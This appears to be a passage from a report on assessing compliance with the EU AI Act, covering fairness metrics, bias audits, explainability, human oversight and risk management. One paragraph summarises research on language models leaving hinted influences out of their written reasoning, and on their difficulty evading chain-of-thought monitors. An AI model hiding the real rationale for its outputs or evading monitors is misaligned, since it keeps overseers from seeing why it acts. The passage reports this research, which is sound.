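B scores better on the worst-to-best ratio, while A scores better on the Gini coefficient. The ratio ignores every group in between, so A's unusually good performance for one group gives it a bad score. The two measures that average over all groups also disagree, because a logarithmic scale gives more weight to A's very low rate. The worst-off group would be better off with A, facing 36 false matches per million instead of 48.

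System A could also get a perfect score on all four measures by raising the best group's error rate from 6 to 36. This would harm that group and help nobody. A buyer should therefore look at each group's error rate as well as the summary.

Measures that combine false matches with missed matches also require choosing how much weight to give each kind of error. Howard and colleagues tested two proposed measures on 126 algorithms, using eight groups' error rates, which they had copied by hand from a NIST report. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, from the Swiss research institute Idiap, takes the largest difference between groups for each kind of error and subtracts the weighted average of these differences from 1. The Inequity Rate, from scientists at NIST, takes the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's for each kind of error, raises each ratio to the power of its weight, and multiplies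 the results.

Both measures proved hard to interpret. False matches are normally much rarer than missed matches, so group differences in false match rates barely affect the first measure. If false match rates differ by 30 in a million and missed match rates by one percentage point, equal weights give a score of about 0.995, and removing the difference in false matches would raise it by only 0.000015. The Inequity Rate has no upper limit and is undefined if the best group had no errors, which becomes more likely as testers divide people into smaller groups. Howard and colleagues proposed a measure based on the Gini coefficient that avoids these problems, but somebody still has to set the weights. In police work, that means weighing the wrongful arrest a false match can lead to against the risk that a missed match leaves a suspect at large.

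Missed matches also depend heavily on image quality, according to NIST. Poor lighting can make them more common for people with dark skin, and an unadjusted camera can do the same for very tall or short people. False matches differ between groups even in excellent pictures. A vendor's fairness score from well-lit portraits is therefore a poor guide to which travelers a badly lit airport gate will fail to match.

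### What the standards contain

The AI Act does not require high-risk systems to be fair as such. Gornet points out that fairness appears in the preamble, while the binding text on data, Article 10, requires representative datasets and measures to detect and reduce possible biases. Most standards on fairness have the same narrow focus.

ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report from 2021, mainly sorts biases by whether they come from human thinking, data or engineering decisions, and lists metrics including equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal predictive value. ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in 2024, builds on it by describing ways to treat unwanted bias throughout the life cycle of systems that classify cases or predict numbers. For instance, a developer might give more weight in training to groups that are under-represented in the data. Such techniques can change a metric, but the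 developer first has to choose which one.

JTC 21's draft on bias, prEN 18283, is meant to contain concepts, measures and requirements. If it becomes a harmonised standard, the requirements will matter most. A requirement to "assess bias with a suitable metric" would let the provider of the quitting tool report equal predictive value and omit the fourfold difference in false positives. A requirement to report selection rates, false positive and false negative rates, and predictive value for each group would prevent that without specifying which gap is acceptable.

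The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers the quality of data for machine learning, with parts on measures, management requirements, processes and governance. Its measures include completeness, balance and representativeness. The European draft prEN 18284 covers the quality and governance of datasets for the AI Act. An assessor can check many of these properties by counting. For example, they can check whether women make up the same share of the training CVs as of the applicants. But a dataset with the right share of women can still contain ten years of decisions by recruiters who marked candidates down for career breaks. Gornet also cites studies in which models trained on perfectly balanced data were still biased.

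For her thesis, Gornet examined the progress of fairness standards up to March 2025. She started from the AI Standards Hub, a British database of more than 400 standards, added others from the websites of standards bodies and from her own knowledge, and arrived at 42. She included drafts, as well as documents from professional associations and one from Microsoft. She noted whether each standard only gave information or also set requirements, and rated the importance of fairness in it from 1 to 3. She also recorded whether it dealt with bias, with accessibility for groups such as people with disabilities, or with the participation of the people affected. She read the standards she could obtain and compared their content.

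Almost half of the 42 standards set requirements, but these were broad. Some require companies to check their data for bias or to consider its effects. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires an organisation to consider how bias affects fairness and to "make adjustments as necessary". Bias was by far the most common theme, with much less on accessibility and participation. Few published standards were mainly about fairness, and those tended to offer definitions and metrics. The most comprehensive standard, IEEE 7003-2024 from the engineers' association IEEE, requires a "bias profile", a record of how the developer has dealt with bias throughout the system's life. None of the standards set a threshold for a fairness metric.

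Gornet's view that AI standards repeat the ethics charters rests partly on this study. She had only descriptions of some standards, including TS 12791, and assigned the ratings herself, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Her finding that the requirements are general is more reliable, because it rests on the texts she read. She explains that this is partly because most of the standards apply to every kind of AI, which keeps them from going into detail, and partly because standards bodies lack the authority to set limits for fairness.

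She would not want them to set thresholds either, partly because a company could meet the minimum and then stop improving. That leaves open whether it helps to prescribe a metric without a threshold, as New York City has tried.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions about hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

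The city's rules require the auditor of a tool that selects candidates to divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The result is the impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule also uses. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The rules set no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 has complied once it has published the figure.

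This is easy to verify, but it leaves a lot out. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25. The audit also does not examine age, disability, or whether the tool's predictions are correct. Small samples make the ratio unreliable too. The CV tool that shortlisted 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women failed the four-fifths rule, but a tool that selects men and women at the same rate in the long run would produce a gap at least that large in about one in seven samples of that size.

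Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered. A firm that says its recruiters make the real decisions may have no duty to publish. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This may mean most tools met the four-fifths rule, but employers with poor results also had a reason to stop using the tool or to conclude the law did not apply to them.

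Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). The paper describes auditors who struggled to get data from employers and software companies, and who disagreed about what made an auditor independent. The law was clear about the formula but much less clear about who had to use it and on what data.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. Rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they have never heard of.

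New York's experience is therefore weak evidence about the metric, but it does show that requiring a calculation achieves little if companies can decide that the requirement does not apply to them and the authority rarely checks.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam measured fairness much more seriously. The city developed Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that officials should investigate for errors or possible fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025 with the city's cooperation. The developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics of an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age.

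Leaving out nationality did not prevent bias. In tests on past cases, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than other applicants. Other characteristics can stand in for nationality, and the model had learned from cases that officials had chosen to investigate. The developers reweighted the training data, which made the difference much smaller.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model for three months on about 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The model was also no better than the city's caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate, and the city ended the project.

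One explanation is that the correction was based on past investigations, and the new applications differed from them. Chance may also have contributed, because only some of the 1,600 applicants were flagged, fewer were flagged wrongly, and dividing those errors by sex and nationality leaves small numbers in each group. Either way, a provider that had tested only on past cases would have reported that it had fixed the bias.

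The city had metrics, an understandable model and people who wanted it to be fair, but it still did not get a usable system. The measurements were still useful because they gave officials a reason to stop before the model affected many more people. But measurements could not settle whether the city should have been ranking welfare applicants by suspicion at all. Some representatives of benefit recipients had opposed that from the start.

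### Why a metric does not settle discrimination

Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A court therefore has to decide whom to compare and whether the defendant can justify the difference. A fairness metric can help the court compare groups, but not decide whether the difference is justified.

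Suppose the tool that shortlists 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women was used for two vacancies. Fifty men and five women applied for the first, and the tool shortlisted 40% of each group, or 20 men and 2 women. Fifty men and 95 women applied for the second, and it shortlisted 20% of each, or 10 men and 19 women. The overall impact ratio is 0.7, but for each vacancy it is 1. Which figure is relevant depends on the complaint. A woman who objects to how the tool treated her application will compare the shortlisting rates for the vacancy she applied for. If the firm's advertisements steered women away from the first job, the overall figure may be more informative.

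Now suppose the ratio is 0.7 within a single vacancy because the tool requires experience of night shifts, which fewer women than men have. The employer may be able to justify that requirement for a hospital's night team, but probably not for a nine-to-five office job. The tool, the data and the metric could be identical in both cases. This is one reason Gornet and Maxwell hold that courts, not standards, must decide whether someone's rights have been violated.

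A fairness metric also detects only differences between the groups that someone chooses to compare. In *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*, Roy, Rizou and colleagues (2025) trained models on a well-known dataset to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They treated a prediction above that amount as the favourable outcome. One model had to give men and women similar rates of favourable outcomes within each occupation, and it did fairly well, with 28% for men and 24% for women. The gap was much larger when the researchers divided people by capital gains, a rough sign of wealth. Among the top 5%, about 90% of men and 86% of women got the favourable outcome, compared with 24% of men and 22% of women among everyone else.

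Whether that gap could be evidence of unlawful discrimination depends on the country. EU law does not protect people from discrimination based on socio-economic status, but ten of the 27 member states have national rules that cover some form of it.

Roy and colleagues also show why a provider can't simply choose the metric that seems most merit-based. In their data, women had high incomes only about 36% as often as men. A model designed to find high earners equally well in both groups reproduced much of that difference, giving women far fewer favourable outcomes. A model with nearly equal selection rates, 26% for women and 28% for men, avoided this, but tended to do so by making more false positive predictions for women. Which model is better depends partly on whether the existing income difference is unfair.

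### What a shared metric is good for

Measurement can still be useful. Gornet objects to thresholds but argues that a standard should define the metrics and how to calculate them, so that everybody measures the same thing. Buyers could then compare products, and authorities could check them by a uniform method. Companies already compete for good results in NIST's face recognition tests.

The NIST tests can be used to compare systems because every system processes the same pictures. New York's audits use the same formula on different groups of applicants. If one vendor reports a ratio of 0.85 from applications to hospitals and another reports 0.92 from applications to software firms, an employer cannot tell which tool is fairer. As with accuracy, a standard would therefore have to specify the population as well as the metric.

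Shared metrics also help outsiders find problems. The journalists who examined COMPAS needed a public records request and months of matching names to court files to discover error rates that the maker could have been required to publish. To compare error rates across ethnic groups, the provider of a hiring tool would still need data on applicants' ethnic origin. The AI Act allows providers to use such data to detect and correct bias only under strict conditions.

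Even so, a standard could require every provider to report all the main metrics by group, with the number of people used to calculate each figure. For COMPAS, the false positive rates of 45% and 23% would have appeared next to the predictive values of 63% and 59%, and courts could have debated which difference to accept before using the scores on defendants.

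## Transparency and human oversight: records can be checked, understanding is harder

Published error rates measure how a system performs on average. An applicant rejected by the CV-screening tool may also want to know what happened in her own case, and whether anyone at the firm could have noticed a mistake. Three articles of the AI Act address these concerns. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee them. An assessor can check a log, but will find it harder to establish whether an explanation is true or whether a tired recruiter would spot a wrong score.

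### Logs

CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft released for public enquiry in May 2026, requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. An event can be a change in the inputs, accuracy, security status or data quality. It can also be an expected change that does not happen, such as when a sensor stops sending readings. The provider decides which events to log based on the dangerous situations it has identified, and must keep reassessing the list.

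The draft's definition of traceability requires that a provider or an authority be able to use the logs to reconstruct how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it was the version on the market and was working within its intended purpose. An assessor could test this for the mole checker by submitting known photographs, disconnecting the camera and installing an update, then looking for each event in the log. She could also draw 299 past results at random and try to identify the software version that produced each one. If she succeeds every time, she can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the results are untraceable, by the same calculation as for accuracy.

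If a possible harm is irreversible, the draft also requires the provider to keep the logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. The Act's general minimum is six months, but a missed melanoma may be discovered only after several years. Keeping patients' data that long creates a privacy risk, and the draft has a clause on privacy too. A separate international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, describes logging in more general terms. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), this standard is expected to support at least part of Article 12 if the Commission approves.

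Logs can also provide evidence about the people overseeing a system. If a recruiter confirmed 400 rejections in 20 minutes, he averaged three seconds on each and can't have read the CVs. But if he took five minutes over each one, the log wouldn't show that he had read them, because he may have been doing something else.

### Documents for the people who use the system

Article 13 requires instructions for use. According to *Transparency requirements for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German engineering association VDE, these instructions must cover the system's capabilities and limitations, planned changes, oversight measures, hardware and maintenance needs, and logging, among other things.

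ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, supplies a shared vocabulary for such documents, and DIN (2026) lists it as a European standard as well. The 2024 draft, which the Slovenian standards body SIST (2024) circulated, sorts information into four levels:

- context, such as effects on workers, consumers and the environment;
- the system, such as its intended purposes, the uses it is unsuitable for, and how its developers tested it;
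- the model, such as the features it uses and how developers built it;
- the datasets, such as where they came from, their biases, and how developers prepared them.

The draft helps organisations identify what they might disclose, but does not specify what every provider must disclose. prEN 18229-2, the European draft on transparency, is meant to do that for the AI Act. According to StandICT.eu, it will contain requirements as well as terms and guidance.

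The instructions have to be complete, correct and clear. An assessor can check completeness against a list. To check correctness, she compares the claims with other evidence, such as checking a claimed recall of 90% against the test report. Clarity depends on the reader, so she has to test the instructions on readers. She might give the CV tool's instructions to 20 recruiters and ask them what a score of 80 means. If 12 of them wrongly answer that the applicant has an 80% chance of doing the job well, the instructions are unclear, even if every sentence in them is true.

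### What counts as an explanation

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) defines explainability as a property that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. It describes what developers, users, auditors and the people affected might want from an explanation, and surveys the methods for producing one. Some models are simple enough for people to follow directly. For the rest, developers often use post hoc methods, which analyse a model after training.

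The specification distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what actually affected the system's decision, from a justification, which is information that would be sufficient to reach the decision, whether or not the system used it. An explanation may express either, so a tool that rejected an applicant for her career break could explain the rejection by her missing language certificate, if that alone would have been enough to reject her. The specification also accepts that an explanation for end users can favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This is reasonable for an applicant who wants to know what to improve in her next application, but dangerous for an auditor looking for discrimination.

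### How software produces an explanation

Feature attribution, a common kind of post hoc explanation, gives each input feature a share of the result. Suppose the CV tool starts every applicant at 80 points. It deducts a total of 30 if the CV shows a career break, if the last job ended more than a year ago, or both. It deducts 5 for a missing language certificate. If all three apply, the applicant scores 45.

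The simplest method is to remove one factor at a time and see how the score changes. With a certificate the applicant would get 50, so the missing certificate accounts for 5 points. Removing either the career break or the old job alone would leave her at 45, because the other triggers the same deduction. The method therefore identifies only the missing certificate as a cause of her lower score.

Another method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It adds the factors in every possible order and averages the effect of each. The career break lowers the score by 30 points when it is added before the old job and by nothing when it is added after, so its average effect is a drop of 15 points.

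| Factor | Removing one at a time | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Career break | 0 | −15 |
| Last job ended over a year ago | 0 | −15 |
| No language certificate | −5 | −5 |
| Total | −5 | −35 |

The Shapley values add up to the full 35 points that the applicant lost, and they show the role of the career break. But she would be wrong to conclude that she would have scored 60 without the break. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A provider that can choose between them can choose the one that doesn't show the role of the career break.

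Real tools involve more choices. Twenty factors have over a million combinations, so software usually estimates the Shapley values from a sample. It also has to replace each factor it removes, for example with a value from another CV, which can produce impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years' experience. If a standard required "feature attribution" without specifying the method and these settings, two assessors could get different explanations.

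### Explanations that do not depend on the model

Some explanation methods fail a more basic test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) examined methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network. The researchers replaced the network's learned values with random numbers, layer by layer, and produced the highlights again. A faithful explanation should change when the learned values are gone. The highlights from some methods did change, but those from guided backpropagation stayed much the same when the researchers randomised the higher layers. Such highlights can look convincing because they trace the edges of objects, which are in the picture regardless of what the network has learned.

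Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In ISO/IEC's terms, the models mostly gave a justification and left out the rationale.

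Later work is more encouraging about hard tasks. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made the misbehaviour so difficult that a model had to work it out in writing. The models then had difficulty hiding it from a monitor that read the text. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) found that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. These results are compatible with the hint experiment, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. Scoring one CV is probably closer to following a hint than to a long calculation, so a fluent paragraph about why an applicant got 45 is weak evidence of the real cause.

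The hint experiment used models from early 2025, and the percentages will differ for newer ones, but the method should stay useful for longer. It shows how an assessor could test explanations without understanding the model. TS 6254 uses the term "behavioural accuracy" for how well a system's actual decisions match what its explanations lead people to expect. To measure this, an assessor could take 200 rejected CVs, change the detail that the tool gave as the reason for each rejection, and count how often the score moves as the explanation implies. A standard could set a minimum for that count. A pass would show that the explanations predict how the tool responds to those changes, not that they describe its workings, though most applicants get less than that today.

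### What Article 14 asks of people

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output, override it, and stop the system. An assessor can inspect something relevant to each of these abilities, but whether people have them also depends on the people themselves.

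| Ability | What an assessor can inspect | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the limits | Training material, attendance lists | Whether overseers can tell when the tool is likely to fail |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Warnings on the screen | How often they accept wrong outputs |
| Interpret the output | Explanation tools | Whether they draw the right conclusions |
| Disregard or override it | The override function, written authority | Whether they use it when they should |
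| Stop the system | A stop button that leads to a safe state | Whether they press it in time |

The European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appears to cover both columns. The table of contents published by DIN (2026) has clauses on functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for bringing the system to a safe state. It divides oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. It also lists the time people have to react, cases where nobody could intervene in time, and overload. One short clause is called "Testing for automation bias". The DIN enquiry on the draft ran until 7 October 2026, so the text may still change. The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, contains guidance on human control and monitoring, and an assessor cannot fail a system on guidance alone. Portail Qualité still listed it as in development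 in July.

For systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. If each reviewer notices 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they stop 84% (1 − 0.4²). But a blurred photograph that misleads one reviewer will often mislead the other. Two signatures in a log prove that two people confirmed the match, but not that the second person checked it independently.

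*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking oversight. The first is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm, for instance, that overseers have had adequate training and that there is a stop button. A recent example is the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Checklists are cheap, but a firm can tick every box without reducing any risk. The second is an experiment in which overseers work with the system and researchers count the errors the overseers catch. Experiments give better evidence, but they take time, money and people who know how to run them, and the results may not carry over to another workplace.

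### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues ran such an experiment for *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to sort breast X-rays into the usual diagnostic categories, and each X-ray came with a suggestion supposedly made by an AI system. After ten X-rays with correct suggestions, the radiologists read another 40, 12 of which had wrong suggestions.

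| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

All 27 of these people were qualified, had the authority to disagree, and could do so with a click, so an inspection would have found nothing wrong. Experience helped, but only five of them were in the most experienced group, and even those five were misled by more than half of the wrong suggestions.

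Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group got correct advice on every case, and the other got advice with deliberate errors on three of the six. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%. The second group may have scored lower partly because it had less good advice, not only because it followed bad advice, and a third group working without AI would have separated the two effects. Still, a certificate from the course would have been poor evidence that a doctor could resist a wrong answer.

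The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but 0.64 better than people without AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, which is what most overseers do. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the human, and to do worse when it was the AI.

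These experiments undermine the assumption that adding a person to a good system makes it safer. Oversight can still be useful, because the experiments measured average performance, and a doctor who slightly lowers the average may still prevent a fatal error. But oversight may get harder as systems improve, because overseers who see one error in a thousand cases have little reason to stay alert and little practice at recognising errors.

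### Hiding known errors among real cases

A standard could require a test much like the mammography experiment. Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and records whether the screeners notice. Spain's AI agency lists a measure called "Awareness. Forced error" in its guide to Article 14, a non-binding aid until the harmonised standards arrive (AESIA, 2025).

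For the mole checker, the tester would collect cases with a known diagnosis, replace some of the software's correct outputs with wrong ones, and mix the cases into the doctors' normal work. The wrong outputs should resemble errors the software makes, including some that are hard to spot. The doctors may know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. In a clinic, the system must also reveal each planted error before it can affect a patient.

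The threshold for passing the test depends on how many uncaught errors the health authority will tolerate. If the software makes 1,000 errors a year and the authority will tolerate 200 that nobody catches, the doctors must catch at least 80%. In a test with 100 planted errors, they would have to catch at least 87 for the tester to state with 95% confidence that their true catch rate is above 80%.

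The tester must also count correct outputs that the doctors reject. Otherwise, doctors who overrule everything would catch all 100 errors and pass. *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems* (2020) likewise distinguishes between clinicians overriding a medical device because it has failed and overriding it because they mistrust its correct decisions. A group of doctors reading the same cases without the software would show which errors come from relying on it and which come from the difficulty of the case.

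If one case in twenty contains a planted error, 100 errors require 2,000 cases. At three minutes each, that is 100 hours of doctors' time, not counting the work of finding the cases and analysing the results. The tester could cut this to 10 hours by planting an error in every second case, but doctors who meet errors that often will become suspicious, and the test will overstate how well they normally catch them. Sharing the 2,000 cases among 20 doctors, with 100 cases and five errors each, makes the result more representative of the clinic, but five errors are too few to judge any one doctor. If a few careless doctors account for most of the misses, the tester also needs a larger sample than the simple calculation gives.

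A pass would show that these doctors, with this screen and this workload, catch most errors of the planted kinds. It would not show that they catch kinds of error the tester did not think of, or that overseers can detect unfairness. Recruiters who each look at one rejected woman's CV may all find the rejection reasonable, even if the tool rejects women twice as often as equally good men. Someone has to examine the totals to see the disparity. Langer and colleagues also note that fairness metrics conflict, so testers may not agree on which outputs are errors.

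It is also unclear who should run the test, because the provider assesses the system before the sale but the overseers work for its customers. According to VDE, customers' duties under Article 26 include carrying out the oversight measures and suspending use if a risk arises. It would be sensible for the provider to test the screen and instructions with typical users before the sale, and for each hospital to plant a few errors in its routine work afterwards, as airports do. The hospital would then notice if its doctors became less vigilant, and could repeat the full test after a major update.

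Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by adding an experiment where a checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but it would miss cases like the radiologists in the mammography study, where the checklist could have shown no problems. It would be better to decide whether to require an experiment by how much the provider relies on people to keep the system safe. If the provider of the mole checker counts on doctors to catch four fifths of the system's errors, it should have to show that they do.

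## Risk and quality management: checking the process, not the product

A provider that relies on doctors to catch its mole checker's errors must also decide how many uncaught errors are too many. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage such risks throughout a system's life. Article 17 requires them to have a quality management system, a documented set of policies, procedures and responsibilities for complying with the Act. The standards for both are process standards, so an assessor checks compliance with them mainly by auditing the organisation.

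### What an auditor does

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the public draft of EN 18286, defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence and judging objectively how far an organisation meets set criteria. A company can audit itself or be audited by a customer or an outside body.

Suppose the provider of the CV-screening tool has a procedure requiring engineers to test every software change for bias and the compliance manager to approve the result before release. An auditor first reads the procedure to see whether it covers what the standard requires. She then picks 20 of last year's 400 changes and asks for the test report and approval for each. She also interviews engineers to check whether they know the procedure and what they do when a change fails the test. If one change was released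 on a Friday and its test report is dated the following Monday, she records a nonconformity. The provider must then correct the problem, look for its cause and check whether it has happened elsewhere.

Because she looks only at a sample, she can miss things. If 20 of the 400 changes went out without approval, a random sample of 20 will contain none of them about 35% of the time.

Even with a larger sample, the auditor would still be comparing the provider's work with the provider's own rules. Suppose the provider's procedure allows a release if the tool selects women at least half as often as men. A version that selects women 0.55 times as often as men passes the bias test, the manager signs, and the auditor finds everything in order. An assessor who applied the four-fifths rule would fail the same version.

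### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 is so far the only AI Act standard with a presumption of conformity. Its draft defines quality as compliance with the law, including the law's protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, includes customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, an employer's satisfaction with a CV tool that discriminates does not count towards the tool's quality.

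Much of the draft concerns who is responsible for what. The provider's top management must make somebody responsible for ensuring that risks to health, safety and fundamental rights are addressed, and approving the measures that reduce those risks must be part of a specific role. The provider must be able to trace each version of a system to its documentation and to the businesses that received it. It must also check that any model or training data it buys meets its requirements, and it remains responsible for work it outsources.

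The draft also requires the provider to translate the law into requirements for its own system that are complete, unambiguous and possible to verify or validate. The provider's test plans must be reproducible and include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The provider therefore has to supply the property, the method and the threshold that the law leaves out. An auditor can object if the threshold is missing, but the draft gives her no figure to compare the provider's threshold with.

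After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadline is two days if the incident involves critical infrastructure, ten days if somebody has died and 15 days otherwise. These deadlines are among the easiest requirements to audit because the auditor can compare dates, but she also needs to look for incidents that the provider never recorded.

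Other parts are optional, so a provider could skip them and still conform. The draft says that a provider "should consider" consulting the people whose rights a system may affect, and that it "can" set up a channel for staff to report concerns confidentially.

According to ETUC, this draft failed its enquiry vote among national standards bodies in January 2026, both on the number of countries in favour and on the share of the population they represent, and drew 1,288 comments. JTC 21 revised the text before the formal vote in June, so some details of the final standard may differ.

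*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls the quality standard, EN 18286, the "structural backbone" of the AI Act's standards, but it depends on the others. The annex to its draft links one clause to the part of Article 17 on risk management, but only if the provider's risk management complies with Article 9. EN 18286 cannot show that this condition is met, and prEN 18228, the standard intended to do so, is still a draft.

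### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not do the same job

Outside auditors can certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, including the competence of their auditors. A certificate can therefore be good evidence that a company manages its AI in an orderly way. The Commission nevertheless rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for Article 17.

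Existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the AI Act is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house research service. The JRC also wanted standards to focus more on the product than on the organisation.

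The two kinds of risk can lead to different decisions. Suppose the CV tool wrongly rejects 300 people a year because they took time out to care for a relative, and none of them finds out why. The provider estimates a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost it €500,000, so its expected loss is €5,000. Fixing the fault would cost €50,000. A provider that considers only its own objectives can reasonably leave the fault unfixed, but one that has to manage risks to people must count the 300 rejections as harm even if nobody sues.

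The contrast is less sharp in practice, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of a system's consequences for individuals and society. But the organisation then uses the results in a risk assessment tied to its own AI objectives.

Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office said in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act. In early 2026 CEN and CENELEC were still preparing to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, though without the legal effect of a harmonised one. A company already certified to it will not have to start again, because the draft of EN 18286 includes a table matching its main clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and copies that standard's rules on documenting nonconformities word for word. The company will mainly have to change what it counts as a risk and tie its procedures to the Act's requirements.

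### One hazard from start to finish

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, describes a process based on product safety. It defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The following example applies the process to the mole checker, with invented numbers.

**Identify.** The provider examines the app's intended purpose, its foreseeable misuse, and the model's characteristics. It finds that the training data contained no melanomas under fingernails, which can look like a dark stripe or a bruise. This gap is the hazard. The hazardous situation arises when someone with such a melanoma photographs the nail and the app labels it "harmless". The harm is that the person delays seeing a doctor and gets treatment too late.

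**Estimate.** Of the app's 100,000 users a year, the provider expects ten to have a melanoma under a nail. It assumes that the app will reassure all ten and that half of them will then delay seeing a doctor, so it expects five delayed diagnoses a year. The severity is high because a delay can be fatal. The estimate of ten melanomas can come from cancer statistics, but the assumption that half of these users will delay is largely a guess about how people behave.

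The Act expects providers to reduce risk through the design of the system before they turn to information for users. Few people would read a warning in the instructions, so the provider makes the app ask where the mark is. If the user answers "under a nail", the app gives no result and tells them to see a doctor. In a test with users, nine out of ten answer correctly. The app will therefore still reassure one of the ten people with a melanoma, and the expected number of delayed diagnoses falls from five a year to 0.5, or one every two years. However, many people with a bruised nail will now see a doctor unnecessarily.

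The 0.5 delayed diagnoses a year that remain are the residual risk, and the provider has to decide whether that is acceptable. It must also judge all the hazards together, because it might accept each one alone but find the total too high. If the app has 30 hazards and each causes 0.5 delayed diagnoses a year, the total is 15.

The process continues after the sale. If doctors report that patients are choosing "finger" instead of "under a nail", the provider has to revise its estimate and perhaps the question.

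An auditor can check most of this in the risk management file, the records that the process produces. She can ask where the estimate of ten melanomas came from, read the report of the user test, and try the question in the app herself. It is harder for her to notice a hazard missing from the list, because the file may look just as complete if nobody at the company thought of fingernails.

### Who decides which risks are acceptable

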